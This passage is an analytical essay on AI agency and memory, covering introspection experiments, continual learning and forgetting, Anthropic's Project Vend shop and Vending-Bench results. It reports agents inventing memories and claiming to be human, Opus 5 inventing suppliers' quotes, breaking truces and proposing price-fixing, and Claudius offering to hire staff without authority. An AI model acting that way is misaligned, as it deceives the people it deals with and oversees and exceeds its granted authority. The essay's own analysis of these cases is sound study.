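Experiments also provide some evidence that models confuse self and other. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, added patterns for 821 concepts to two large open models and asked whether they detected an injected thought. Qwen3, the better of the two, did so in up to 54% of its coherent answers, depending on where in the network the researchers added the pattern, and neither model gave false alarms. But Qwen3 mostly detected that something was odd without identifying the concept. It named the right one at most 14% of the time, and three-quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple". The researchers also asked whether a different model had received an injected thought. For many places in the network, the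 model said yes just as often as it did about itself. For others, it said yes more often about itself, so there was some real self-detection.

### How much self-knowledge an agent needs

An agent may not need the kind of self-knowledge Zakharova asks for. By Comşa and Shanahan's "lightweight" definition, a system introspects if it accurately describes an internal state that helped cause the description. François Kammerer and Keith Frankish, whom Zakharova also discusses, require that the system can use such information to control its behaviour. Both definitions leave open whether the system is conscious or has a special, infallible view of itself.

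Zakharova answers that this makes introspection far too common. A set of thermostats that monitor the rooms of a house, share their readings and adjust the heating is monitoring itself, but nobody would say it introspects. This is a good reason to use the word "introspection" more sparingly, but it isn't an objection to the claim that functional self-monitoring gives an agent the self-knowledge it needs to act. The ticket agent has to know whether it has already paid, and a reliable payment record is enough for that. People also check their sent messages to find out what they promised, and they are still the ones who made the promise.

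The thermostats do show that agency takes more than self-monitoring, since an agent must also have aims and pursue them over many steps. *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors*, a forum post, connects self-monitoring to agency by defining an action, roughly, as a belief that becomes true because the predictor holds it. A person's prediction "I will pick up that glass" counts as an action if it reliably leads to picking up the glass, while "The sun will rise" doesn't, because the sun would rise anyway. By this definition, a model in the box game can make "I will open box 1" true by predicting it, but not "The prize is in box 1." The deluded model moves from the first prediction to the second as if it could make both true. An agent therefore has to distinguish what it can bring about from what it can only find out, which requires accurate information about its own actions, whatever the source.

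Records of actions have limits too. Zakharova argues that a stored conversation doesn't give a model the continuity of a person, whose memories, beliefs and desires cause one another over time. Even if agency requires less than this, a list of past actions leaves out a good deal, such as what kind of thing the agent is. The Claude model that Anthropic put in charge of a shop was confused about that.

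Mistakes about where a sentence came from also get harder to correct the longer the sentence is kept. If the ticket agent saves "railcard valid" in its notes on Friday, on Monday it will find no sign that this was a guess. Ortega and colleagues point out that the same thing can happen on a larger scale when a model's output is included in its later training data. The model would then learn from its own guesses as if they were an expert's, and the delusion would end up in its weights.

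## A model with fixed weights and the problem of lasting learning

An incorrect written note can mislead an agent for months. But even an agent whose notes are all correct may fail to learn its job, because people learn a great deal at work that they never write down. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) illustrates this with the saxophone, which a child learns by playing, listening and adjusting. Suppose instead that the teacher sends each student away at the first mistake and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. Patel thinks even the best notes wouldn't teach a student to play this way, yet writing instructions is the only way users can teach a language model.

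### Two new editors

Patel's test case is a video editor. Suppose a channel hires two in January, a person and an AI agent with fixed weights. In the first week, the host tells both never to put music under an interview. Both then cut hundreds of clips, and the host corrects their work. By July, the human editor knows the rule and has developed a feel for how long to pause after a joke. Patel would expect the AI editor to know the rule but to have picked up much less of the rest. In June 2025, he gave even odds that by 2032 an AI editor would understand a channel as well after six months as a person does.

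He had spent over a hundred hours building small tools with language models. When he wrote an essay with a model, its first few suggestions were bad. They improved after he rewrote a paragraph and showed the model the result, but it lost what it had learned when the session ended.

The saxophone comparison slightly understates what a model can do with notes. The next student in the story is a beginner, whereas each new session starts with a broadly trained model. Its notes often only have to cover what is specific to a new employer, much as a professional saxophonist can learn a band's arrangements from paper. The comparison works better for skills the model doesn't have yet. Claude also writes most of Anthropic's new code despite its fixed weights, although Patel had expected written summaries to work better in software than elsewhere because so much of the work is text.

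### Where the AI editor's experience could go

There are five main places to keep what happens between January and July.

| Place | What stays | What goes missing | Do facts carry over? | Do skills carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | The exchange, word for word | Everything, when the session ends | Yes, within the session | Often, within the session, through examples |
| Compacted summary | The main rules and decisions | Most examples and many reasons | If the summary includes them | Very little |
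| Notes with retrieval | What someone wrote down | What nobody wrote down or the search misses | Yes | As procedures or programs |
| Added fine-tuning | Changes to weights from a batch of past work | Exact records, sometimes older abilities | Unreliably | Yes, with enough good examples |
| Weight updates during use | Changes to weights after each new experience | The same, with less time for checks | Unreliably | In small experiments so far |

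A model with fixed weights learns best from examples in its context window. If it sees twenty clips before and after the host's corrections, it can imitate the changes without anyone stating the rule behind them. But as *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) points out, the improvement disappears when the feedback is no longer in the context. The amount of material is also a problem. If each working day produced 50,000 tokens of transcripts and comments, 120 days would produce six million.

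A summary saves space by dropping details, which may include the ones that made a lesson useful. Patel found that after compaction, the coding agent Claude Code often reversed an improvement that had taken them a lot of work, because the summary left out the reason for it. Compaction worked well in the ARC-AGI-3 games, but a game's rules are much easier to summarise than a host's sense of humour.

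Notes can last for years, and some can contain skills. *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning* (Liu and van der Schaar, 2025) describes Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft and saves each new skill as a program it can run again. The AI editor could similarly save a script that evens out the sound, though a script for timing jokes is harder to imagine. Voyager also chooses what to learn next, but it never changes how it learns, which its designers fixed. Liu and van der Schaar think this will limit such agents when their work changes. The human editor, by contrast, can notice that she learns more from watching the host edit than from reading his comments, and ask to sit in.

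### Forgetting without changing a weight

Adding a page of notes doesn't erase the others, so notes might be safe from forgetting. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, using Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash. The model's weights stayed fixed while it worked through blocks of 50 tasks, and the kind of task changed from block to block. They compared three methods of learning from results. ReasoningBank saves a lesson from each task and retrieves the lesson from the task most like the new one. GEPA rewrites a section of the agent's instructions. Meta-Harness can also edit the agent's memory files, skills and control code. Averaged over four sequences of tasks, agents using ReasoningBank finished 2.5 percentage points better than they started, compared with 3.7 for GEPA and 1.4 for Meta-Harness.

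These gains are small, partly because the agents lost some of what they learned. In one sequence, the first 50 requests left out necessary information, so the agent had to ask the user for it. The next 50 included everything, and the agent lost marks for needless questions. After the first block, the agent using GEPA asked for missing information in 29.8% of test cases, up from about 5%, and its success rate on such cases had risen by 15.5 points. After the second block, it asked in 11.2% of them and kept 2.5 points of the gain. The agent needed to learn to ask only when information was missing, but each block covered only one of the two situations, and training on the second largely undid what the agent had learned from the first.

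ReasoningBank doesn't overwrite its lessons, but it can retrieve the wrong one. Its gain on the incomplete requests fell from 12.5 points to 4.5 because the complete and incomplete requests used almost the same words. By the end, it retrieved a lesson from the complete requests for 52% of the incomplete ones. The AI editor could make the same mistake by retrieving "no music" when it cuts a trailer, which needs music. Retrieval worked much better when the subjects were very different. ReasoningBank showed no forgetting in a sequence that moved from science experiments to software tools to databases.

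Space also matters when every task shares one set of instructions. In another sequence, GEPA had written seven sections of advice on databases. When a different kind of work arrived, it condensed them from 3,386 characters to 1,034, and by the end of the sequence a four-point gain on one of the databases had disappeared. Nobody had told the agents that the work would change or that they should protect old skills. Agents told this in advance might do better, although new employees don't usually get that warning either.

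### A two-task example of catastrophic forgetting

Changing the weights could preserve skills that nobody can put into words. For example, training on corrected clips could teach a model where to cut for a joke without anyone explaining the timing. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task badly damages performance on an old one. Researchers had demonstrated it in neural networks by 1989.

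A model with two weights is enough to show how it happens. Suppose the model predicts the best length of a clip, in seconds, as

length = a + b × t,

where t is 0 for an interview and 1 for a trailer. Interviews should last 60 seconds and trailers 20. Training on interviews first gives a = 60 and leaves b at 0. Training then continues on trailers alone. The model predicts 60 seconds, which is 40 too many. Both weights affect this prediction equally, so standard training lowers each by 20, to a = 40 and b = −20. The model now gets trailers right, but it predicts 40 seconds for interviews. The weights a = 60 and b = −40 would have been right for both, but nothing in the trailer examples favoured them.

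Mixing some old interviews into the second round of training would fix this, because only a = 60 and b = −40 fit both kinds of clip. Freezing a and training only b would also work. LoRA, a popular method, similarly freezes a model's original weights and trains a small set of added ones. According to *Learning through Discernment* (2026), earlier research found that models learn less this way than with full fine-tuning but also forget less. They still forget because LoRA's added weights can change the response to any input, whereas b affects only trailers.

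### Twenty facts, one at a time

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) measured forgetting by training a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on twenty invented facts in sequence. One was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10°C. They tested whether the model could both repeat a fact and use it, for example to work out whether a Zorvathine vessel could hold liquid nitrogen.

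The final model correctly answered 1% of questions about the first nineteen facts when training repeated each fact in two fixed formats, and 46% when training used 24 varied examples of each. The varied examples also made new facts easier for the model to use, whereas after repetition it could often state a fact but not apply it. Putting a fact in the prompt is still far more reliable than training the model on it. The original model scored 91% this way, though by a more lenient standard.

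Surprisingly, how well the model retained a fact depended on how the researchers taught later facts, and hardly at all on how they had taught the fact itself. After ten more facts taught by repetition, the model correctly answered 8% to 9% of questions about the original fact. After ten taught through varied examples, it correctly answered 44% to 48%. So careless training in June could make the AI editor forget much of what it learned in January, even if the January training was excellent.

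A model can forget a fact in this sense and still contain traces of it that it can't use. O'Neill and colleagues looked at 54 cases in which the model had learned a fact through repetition and later failed every question about it. Learning the fact had made the model assign a higher probability to a sentence stating it, and in the median case 69% of that increase remained. The study used small models and strange facts, most of which contradicted common knowledge, so a model might retain a host's preferences more easily.

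### Models that prepare their own lessons

If varied examples work so much better, a model could write its own. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, trained a model to do this with a method called SEAL. The model reads a passage, writes out what follows from it and trains on what it wrote. It then answers questions without seeing the passage, and reinforcement learning rewards it for writing material that leads to better answers. SEAL raised accuracy from 33.5% to 47.0%, and the model's own material worked better than material written by GPT-4.1, a much stronger model.

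SEAL also helped a small model learn a skill, solving visual puzzles. Given a few examples of a puzzle, the model chose how to train itself on them. After it practised making this choice, 72.5% of its attempts led to the right answer, up from 20%. But the test used only eight puzzles, chosen from those the model could solve with the right training.

These results show that a model can help make useful changes to its own weights, but not that the changes last. *STABLE* (2025) points out that SEAL doesn't control what a new edit overwrites, so successive edits can erase earlier ones. It adds a gate that tests each edit and weakens or rejects any that would do too much damage.

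*Nested Learning* (2025) tries to solve the problem by designing the model with several levels of memory that update at different speeds, so that fast levels can follow the current conversation while slow ones protect older knowledge. Its experiments cover continual learning and adapting an already trained model, but some of them measure how well the model answers questions about long documents. That ability is useful for the AI editor, but it falls far short of remembering six months of work.

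Real feedback is also messier than a passage with questions attached. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* notes that one comment from a user may imply several changes that apply in different situations, or may support no lasting change at all. "Lose the music" might be about interviews, one song or the host's mood that day. The paper's proposed method tries to work out where each change should apply before altering the weights. *Learning through Discernment* studies a small model that learns from its user on the job. It divides the work into day and night, echoing a theory that the human brain learns quickly from experience and consolidates what it learned later. The paper also cites earlier findings that models can get worse by training on their own output. An AI editor would run this risk if it treated every clip the host didn't complain about as a success.

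The two approaches could be combined. *Harness-Model Collaboration for Long-Horizon Continual Learning* (2026) observes that earlier methods either kept notes or changed the weights, without deciding which experience belongs in which. For the AI editor, it would make sense to keep the sponsor's name in the notes, since it may change next month, and joke timing in the weights.

Ryan Greenblatt, replying to Patel, thought that simple fine-tuning with some reinforcement learning could already handle Patel's podcast tasks, but that nobody had turned it into an easy-to-use product. He thought people at work mostly notice when something goes well or badly and learn a lot from it, and that models could do the same. Models were worse at judging their own work and needed more examples, but he saw these as shrinking differences of degree. An author of the *AI 2027* scenario gave even odds of humanlike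 learning on the job by the end of 2028, four years earlier than Patel's estimate, because AI would by then be speeding up AI research. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is even more confident. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with ideas from his own work, though he has also co-founded a company to build agents that learn continuously.

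### What working agents do now

Products such as Claude Cowork and Codex keep their memory in the harness. According to *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), the products' designers set the procedures for storing memories and skills, and the agent has some choice over what to keep and reuse.

Besides forgetting, there is a commercial reason to keep the weights fixed. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of updating a released model is that it loses its certification. Benchmark results, safety reviews and customers' own tests all apply to one exact set of weights, so a model that changed every night would need to be checked again each time. The paper proposes a method that limits the updates so that the released file stays the same, but it describes one step of its argument as still open.

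*Continual Learning Exam* tests what agents with fixed weights can learn from connected work. Experts wrote 120 jobs, each with five assignments that build on one another. In one job, an engineer finds out which bug fixes affect the company's chips, and must later use the findings to repair a chip and warn customers. An agent must pass each assignment to reach the next, and those it never reaches count as failures. The best of 17 combinations of model and harness was Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code. Even with a second attempt after feedback, it passed 47.67% of the assignments and finished 28 of the 120 jobs.

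The scoring alone could produce this result, so it isn't clear evidence of poor learning. An agent that learned nothing and had a 75% chance of passing each assignment would pass about 46% of them and finish 24% of the jobs, almost the same as Opus 5. Later assignments have more requirements, so doing equally well on them might even be a sign of learning. Comparing these results with those of the same agent starting every job with its memory reset would help show whether it learned, and *Continual Learning Exam* recommends this for future work.

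### A score of zero

*A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, gives both GPT-4 and GPT-5 zero out of ten for long-term memory storage. Its sample tasks include recalling the name of someone the user met yesterday and formatting a balance sheet to a standard discussed earlier in the week. The paper scores only those two models, so the scores don't cover later agents.

Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortion" for using a system's strength in one area to hide its weakness in another. Their main example is putting an entire history into a long context window because the model can't store it. They say this takes a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention and won't work for tasks that require weeks of accumulated context. They also argue that document search doesn't replace a memory that grows with experience. They suggest that a real long-term memory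 might be a LoRA module that keeps adjusting the model's weights.

A high total score could hide a kind of amnesia. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) deals with this by combining scores so that strengths can't make up for weaknesses. For example, GPT-5 scored 100, 0, 25 and 50 on four parts of working memory. The ordinary average of these scores is about 44, but the geometric mean, which multiplies them together, is close to zero.

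Calling these workarounds a "contortion" makes sense only if memory belongs inside the model. People use calendars, and in most jobs nobody would count that against them. The objection is more convincing as a prediction that the workarounds will fail where a real memory wouldn't, and Chen and colleagues' results support that prediction to some extent. An experienced human editor probably wouldn't forget when music is allowed just because she had spent a week on trailers.

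Some people have argued that a long enough context window would be sufficient for AGI. *AI-native Memory* (2024) argues that this would work only if the model could both find the relevant information anywhere in an enormous record and draw every necessary conclusion from the raw record in one step. In July, the AI editor would have to find a remark from February and infer the host's taste from thousands of separate corrections, whereas the human editor did most of that inference as she went along.

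Others think good notes are already enough for people who use them well. In *Why Dwarkesh Is Wrong About AGI*, Miessler says the limits Patel complains about exist only for people who aren't fully using the technology. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Mowshowitz says that once he has worked out how to get AI to do something, the problem stays solved. That is an advantage over employees, since each new one has to be trained. But in both cases, the user has done much of the learning. If the host spends a hundred hours improving the AI editor's instructions, some of the editor's progress since January comes from the host's learning.

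### Learning speed as the goal

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) propose replacing generality as the goal with an AI that can learn to outperform people at anything people do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure progress by how quickly it acquires new skills. They argue that human intelligence isn't general either. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but an ordinary computer can beat him, so people are good at chess only by human standards.

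Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk have replied that brains are general in the sense that they could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that people can handle only a tiny share of possible problems. Both points can be true, and neither affects the case for measuring how fast a system learns. On that measure, the AI editor's result depends on how it changed between January and July, not on how much it knew when it arrived.

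But speed doesn't measure whether learning lasts. An editor who learned the host's preferences in an hour each morning and forgot them every night would count as a quick learner. If relearning took a minute, the forgetting would hardly matter, but if it took two weeks, the channel would never get a finished video. An editor who learned slowly but forgot nothing might then be the better employee.

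### What to measure in July

The channel could settle much of this by testing the AI editor on new clips in January and July and counting how many the host accepts unchanged. If the figure rises from 50% to 80%, some of the increase may come from easier material or a less demanding host. To separate out the effect of experience, the channel should also give the July clips to a fresh copy of the agent with an empty memory. *AgentStream* (2026) calls the difference between the two July scores the "evolution gain". If the fresh copy scores 60%, experience accounts for 20 of the 30 points. The underlying model must also stay the same throughout, or the effect of a better model could be mistaken for learning.

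To test transfer, the channel could launch a cookery series, a kind of work new to both the experienced agent and the fresh copy. If the experienced agent scores 70% and the fresh copy 60%, half of the gain carries over to new work. The channel should also retest the experienced agent on the kind of work it did in January, since it may have lost old skills while learning new ones.

The remaining test is to delete the notes. With fixed weights and no other memory, the AI editor is then identical to the fresh copy and scores 60%, so we know without running the test that its learning was in the notes. The human editor might fall from 80% to 75% without hers. The test is more informative for an agent that also updates its weights. If that agent scored 72% without its notes, the weights alone would preserve 12 of the 20 points.

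Deleting the notes fairly tests whether the model has learned. If the whole system is being tested, however, it shouldn't have to pass this test, because deleting the notes removes part of the system, just as taking away Otto's notebook would. But the system should have to keep its own notes in order. For example, the host might correct the AI editor's notes every evening, then stop in July. If the score is still 80% in December, the system can maintain what it learned. If the score has dropped to 65% while the work stayed the same, the host was responsible for much of what the system remembered.

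## A model put in charge of a shop

The host keeps sending the AI editor clips, so the editor never has to decide what to do next, but someone who runs a business has to work that out alone. In 2025, Anthropic put a Claude model in charge of a small shop in its San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first attempt, in which the shop lost money and the model spent a night and a morning claiming to be a person.

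### A fridge, some baskets and a tungsten cube

The shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and a tablet for self-checkout. Anthropic ran it for about a month with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems. The shopkeeper, nicknamed Claudius, was Claude Sonnet 3.7 with instructions saying that it owned a vending machine, had to make a profit, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It chose the stock, set the prices, searched the web for suppliers and talked to customers on Slack, the office messaging service. It also kept notes, because the shop's full history would not have fit in its context window.

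People did all the physical work. Andon Labs' staff restocked the fridge, and the instructions listed an hourly fee for this. They also acted as the wholesaler without telling Claudius, whose email tool couldn't reach the outside world. By August, there were seven machines in the offices of AI and related companies, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). Agents made all the business decisions, and people could help with ordering and restocking for a fee.

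Claudius found specialist suppliers quickly and refused requests for harmful goods, but it was a poor trader. A customer offered $100 for six cans of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which cost $15 online, and Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free, and continued after a customer pointed this out. When one employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others wanted metal cubes too, and Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. The shop's value fell most steeply when Claudius bought a lot of them and sold them at a loss.

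Claudius also gave Anthropic's staff a 25% discount. One employee remarked that staff made up 99% of its customers, so nearly everyone got the discount. Claudius agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

### The blue blazer

On 31 March 2025, Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking with someone named Sarah at Andon Labs, but nobody of that name worked there. When an Andon Labs employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight, it claimed to have visited 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address in the cartoon, to sign its contract in person. The next morning it promised to deliver orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Staff objected that a language model can't wear clothes, and Claudius tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team.

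The episode ended when Claudius realized it was April Fool's Day. Its notes then described a meeting where security staff told it that someone had modified it, as a joke, to believe it was a person. No such meeting took place, but Claudius gave this explanation to the staff and went back to work.

Anthropic doesn't know what caused the episode. Claudius had been given some false information about its setup, such as that it was using email when its messages went through Slack. Better self-monitoring might have shown that the conversation with Sarah never happened, since Claudius's records didn't contain it. But its instructions already called it "a digital agent", so it had the information it needed and failed to use it. The recovery isn't very reassuring either, because it relied on another invented memory.

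### Checklists and a chief executive

Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report came out in December 2025. Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, neither of which Anthropic had trained specifically to manage a shop. Its inventory showed what each item had cost, and it had software for tracking customers and orders, a web browser, reminders, and payment links for collecting money before ordering. It still had to check with a person before buying anything. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, and Anthropic opened branches in New York and London because staff there wanted them.

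Anthropic added two more agents. One, Clothius, designed and ordered custom clothing and other branded goods, many of which made a decent profit. The other, Seymour Cash, was the chief executive, meant to set targets and stop the giveaways. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half. But Cash approved about eight of every nine requests to treat a customer leniently. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which cost the shop an item's whole price rather than the part lost to a discount. In one message, it was $63.55 off when stating how far it was from its own sales target. On some nights, Cash and another agent wrote to each other about "eternal transcendence" until morning.

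Anthropic thinks the shop may have made money in spite of its chief executive, which ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots. Anthropic thinks Clothius did better partly because it had a clearly separate job.

Anthropic gives much of the credit to a new requirement that Claudius look up prices and delivery times before making an offer on a new product. Claudius then quoted higher prices and longer waits, but these were more realistic. Anthropic says it had rediscovered that bureaucracy matters, because procedures preserve lessons from past mistakes. This seems plausible, but the models, tools and instructions all changed during the trial, so nobody can say how much each contributed. Putting Sonnet 3.7 back in charge with the new procedures would have helped to separate their effects.

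### What put each failure right

| Capacity | A failure in the office shop | What put it right |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a goal | Discounts returned days after Claudius had ended them | Better instructions, and probably newer models |
| Noticing its own mistakes | Claudius sold metal cubes for less than they cost | The harness, by showing costs and requiring checks, but people had to catch legal errors |
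| Resisting pressure | Persistent customers got free goods | Better instructions in part, and people when those failed |
| Acting unprompted | Claudius ignored $100 for a $15 drink | Nothing clearly, though later agents have shown more initiative |
| Paying its way | The shop lost money | Newer models and a better harness together |

Models have clearly improved at keeping a goal. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had models run a simulated vending machine. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet couldn't stock the machine, looked for a support team that didn't exist, and sent formal notice that the business was closing. When the business kept incurring fees, the model sent an emergency complaint. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a harder successor that lasts a simulated year and includes dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. Models start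 with $500. In February 2026, Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had finished with an average of just over $8,000. TechFeed reported that by July Claude Opus 5 had reached $11,182, with each run taking 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

Newer models may pursue the goal too hard. In the Arena version of the test, where AI agents run competing machines, Opus 5 invented competitors' quotes to bargain with suppliers and broke 11 truces with its rivals. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 paid only $8.54 in refunds across six runs. The model recognised that fixing prices could break US law, but later proposed similar arrangements. However, models in the benchmark are instructed to do whatever it takes to maximise their bank balance.

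Breaking more truces didn't win Opus 5 the contest. GPT-5.6 Sol broke only two and finished with about $7,400, compared with Opus 5's $7,000. (Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) gives Opus 5's balance as $11,182, but that was its score when playing alone.)

Better behaviour hasn't always come with better results. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports less price-fixing than in earlier models, but also worse performance. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the next model moved back towards the earlier behaviour and rationalised it. A good shopkeeper has to pursue a goal within its limits, and a bank balance doesn't measure whether those limits were kept.

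Claudius rarely noticed its own mistakes but often recognised one when somebody mentioned it, as with the staff discount. A required price check is in effect a reminder to look for a mistake every time, which may be why the procedure helped so much. However, it catches only the kinds of mistake that someone has foreseen. When an engineer asked to lock in a price now for onions in January, Claudius and Cash were ready to agree until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claudius also offered an employee $10 an hour to guard the fridge, and a colleague had to point out that Claudius had no authority to hire anyone and that the wage was below California's minimum.

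Agents in charge of larger businesses in 2026 also made mistakes because they forgot things. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes Luna, an agent that manages a San Francisco shop called Andon Market. Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but it had forgotten its own policy and needed a reminder. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes Mona, which runs a Stockholm café for Andon Labs. Mona bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. An Andon Labs employee explained that Mona forgets an order once the record leaves its context window. A stock list that the harness always displays would probably prevent this, much as the improved inventory helped Claudius.

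The office shop's resistance to pressure is harder to judge, since discounts fell partly because Anthropic's staff got tired of asking for them. Staff still tricked the agent, Claudius, in other ways. During a vote on the chief executive's name, one employee persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for "Big Dawg", a name suggested by a colleague called Mihir. Claudius then announced that Mihir had become the actual chief executive, and Anthropic had to take back control. Journalists at The Wall Street Journal, whom Anthropic let test both versions of the setup, were even more successful. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) reports that they talked the agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and all its stock.

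Claudius could refuse people, since it turned down harmful requests from the start. Anthropic suspects that training models to be helpful made it treat customers as a friend would rather than as a business would. Opus 5's tiny refunds suggest that a newer model with a strict enough target can be hard on customers, though its customers were simulated and probably less inventive than journalists.

Claudius showed little initiative in the first phase. It raised a price because of high demand only once, from $2.50 to $2.95 for a kind of citrus fruit, and customers suggested that it sell metal goods and take pre-orders. Mona did much more after brief instructions to run a profitable, friendly café and work out the details. It arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff, obtained permits for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. But Mona ran on a different company's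 model and had a different job, so the comparison doesn't show whether the model or the harness made the difference.

Neither of the larger businesses has clearly covered its costs. The café took in $5,700 in its first month or so and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget, though some of that went on setup. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) was more favourable. In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) summarised a reporter's visit to Andon Market, which had no customers and was losing money fast. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except to advertise Andon Labs. If so, its losses are partly a marketing expense and are weaker evidence about the agent.

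Even in simulation, agents earn far less than a good human strategy could. Andon Labs estimates that such a strategy would earn about $63,000 a year on Vending-Bench 2, nearly six times Opus 5's balance. *AutoVend* (2026) tested five agents on managing a network of vending machines in which every restocking visit costs money. Four of them did worse than a simple program that orders stock by fixed rules. Profit is therefore a poor measure of autonomy, since few people would call that program autonomous, and many people who act autonomously run shops that fail.

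### What a bacterium has that Claudius lacks

An everyday test of autonomy would be to leave the shopkeeper alone for a year and see whether the shop did well. Suppose some future Claudius passes, earning as much as a good human manager without anyone having to rescue it. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, would still deny that it was a genuinely autonomous agent. They set three conditions:

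- Individuality: the system produces or sustains itself, and so distinguishes itself from its environment.
- Normativity: what the system needs in order to keep going determines what is good or bad for it.
- Interactional asymmetry: the system is the source of its dealings with the environment and regulates them by its own norms.

A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three. Its metabolism builds its parts and the membrane around them, which makes sugar good for it and poison bad, and it swims accordingly. Barandiaran and Almendros don't require metabolism, because they think a network of habits can also sustain itself. For example, a philosopher who struggles to write a good paper is partly acting to remain a philosopher. But Barandiaran and Almendros do require the system itself to be the source of what happens. A nurse's care is good for a hospital patient, but it isn't the patient's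 action.

They argue that a language model fails the individuality condition because people build and maintain it and its own activity doesn't change it. They add that it's hard to say what the system is, since the candidates include the text, the network and the hardware. Project Vend illustrates this difficulty, because everyone went on calling the shopkeeper Claudius although Anthropic replaced the model twice.

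People wrote Claudius's bankruptcy rule into its instructions, and when the shop lost money, they gave it better tools and more branches. So the rule may not meet the normativity condition, even though it described what the shop needed to survive. People could make the threat of bankruptcy real by having the shop pay for its own computing and switching the agent off when it couldn't. Barandiaran and Almendros could reply that people would still have chosen the rule and could suspend it, which they can't do with a bacterium's need for sugar.

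Barandiaran and Almendros think language models partly meet the third condition, because a harness lets a model influence what it does later. If Claudius sets a reminder on Tuesday to follow up with a supplier on Friday, that reminder prompts Friday's message. But the process began with an instruction to make a profit, so they think it falls short of genuine agency.

### Agency by degrees

Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, a University of Michigan working paper updated in July 2026, treat agency as a process and an agent as a system capable of it. They list seven capacities, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser degree:

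1. Representing its surroundings, its own state and the actions open to it.
2. Having goals and directing its resources towards them.
3. Estimating how much value each possible action would bring.
4. Choosing and starting an action.
5. Planning sequences of actions and monitoring its progress.
6. Learning from differences between what it expected and what happened.
7. Doing all this without outside control.

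Chai and Railton give each system a profile of its agency rather than ranking them all on one scale. A sponge larva that swims towards light and finds a place to settle on a reef has a modest profile, and so does a robot vacuum cleaner that learns the shape of a room. They see little reason to deny that either is an agent, as long as we remember how limited it is. Claudius's profile would be uneven. It was fairly good at finding suppliers and carrying out plans, but in the first phase it learned very little from its losses. A process can also involve more agency at one moment than at another. Claudius exercised more agency when it tracked down a supplier of Dutch chocolate milk than when it gave a discount because someone had asked.

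Barandiaran and Almendros would consider this too generous. They make that objection to the philosopher Luciano Floridi's description of systems like GPT as agency without intelligence. They argue that not every output of a system is an action. Reaching for a bicycle is an action, but being blown towards it by the wind is only an event. Chai and Railton reasonably reply that a vacuum cleaner crossing a room may follow the same path as dust in a draught, but it uses information and its own resources to get something done. That difference helps to explain and predict its behaviour, whoever chose its goal. They note that people still set most AI agents' final goals, but they don't think agency in general requires this.

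A capable agent can pass the everyday test and fail the stricter one because the everyday test only measures how much help an agent needs once it has a goal. For the stricter test, Barandiaran and Almendros ask where the goal comes from and whether anything is at stake for the agent itself. A better model or a checklist can reduce the help an agent needs without changing the source of its goals or giving it anything at stake. A bacterium meets their conditions but couldn't run a shop. They accept that language models with the right additions may already be "autonomous agents" in a looser sense, meaning automatic systems that work efficiently through many tasks.

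They also suggest that the lack of self-made norms may make a system safer, because one that could set its own norms could also revolt. But Opus 5's behaviour in the Arena shows that this offers limited protection. People gave it the goal of making money, and it invented quotes and broke truces without being told to. Chai and Railton warn that an agent free to choose its own means can do harm even when someone else has chosen the end. Their list is therefore the more useful standard for an owner deciding whether to hand over a shop. The stricter standard matters more if the question is whether the model has any interests of its own.

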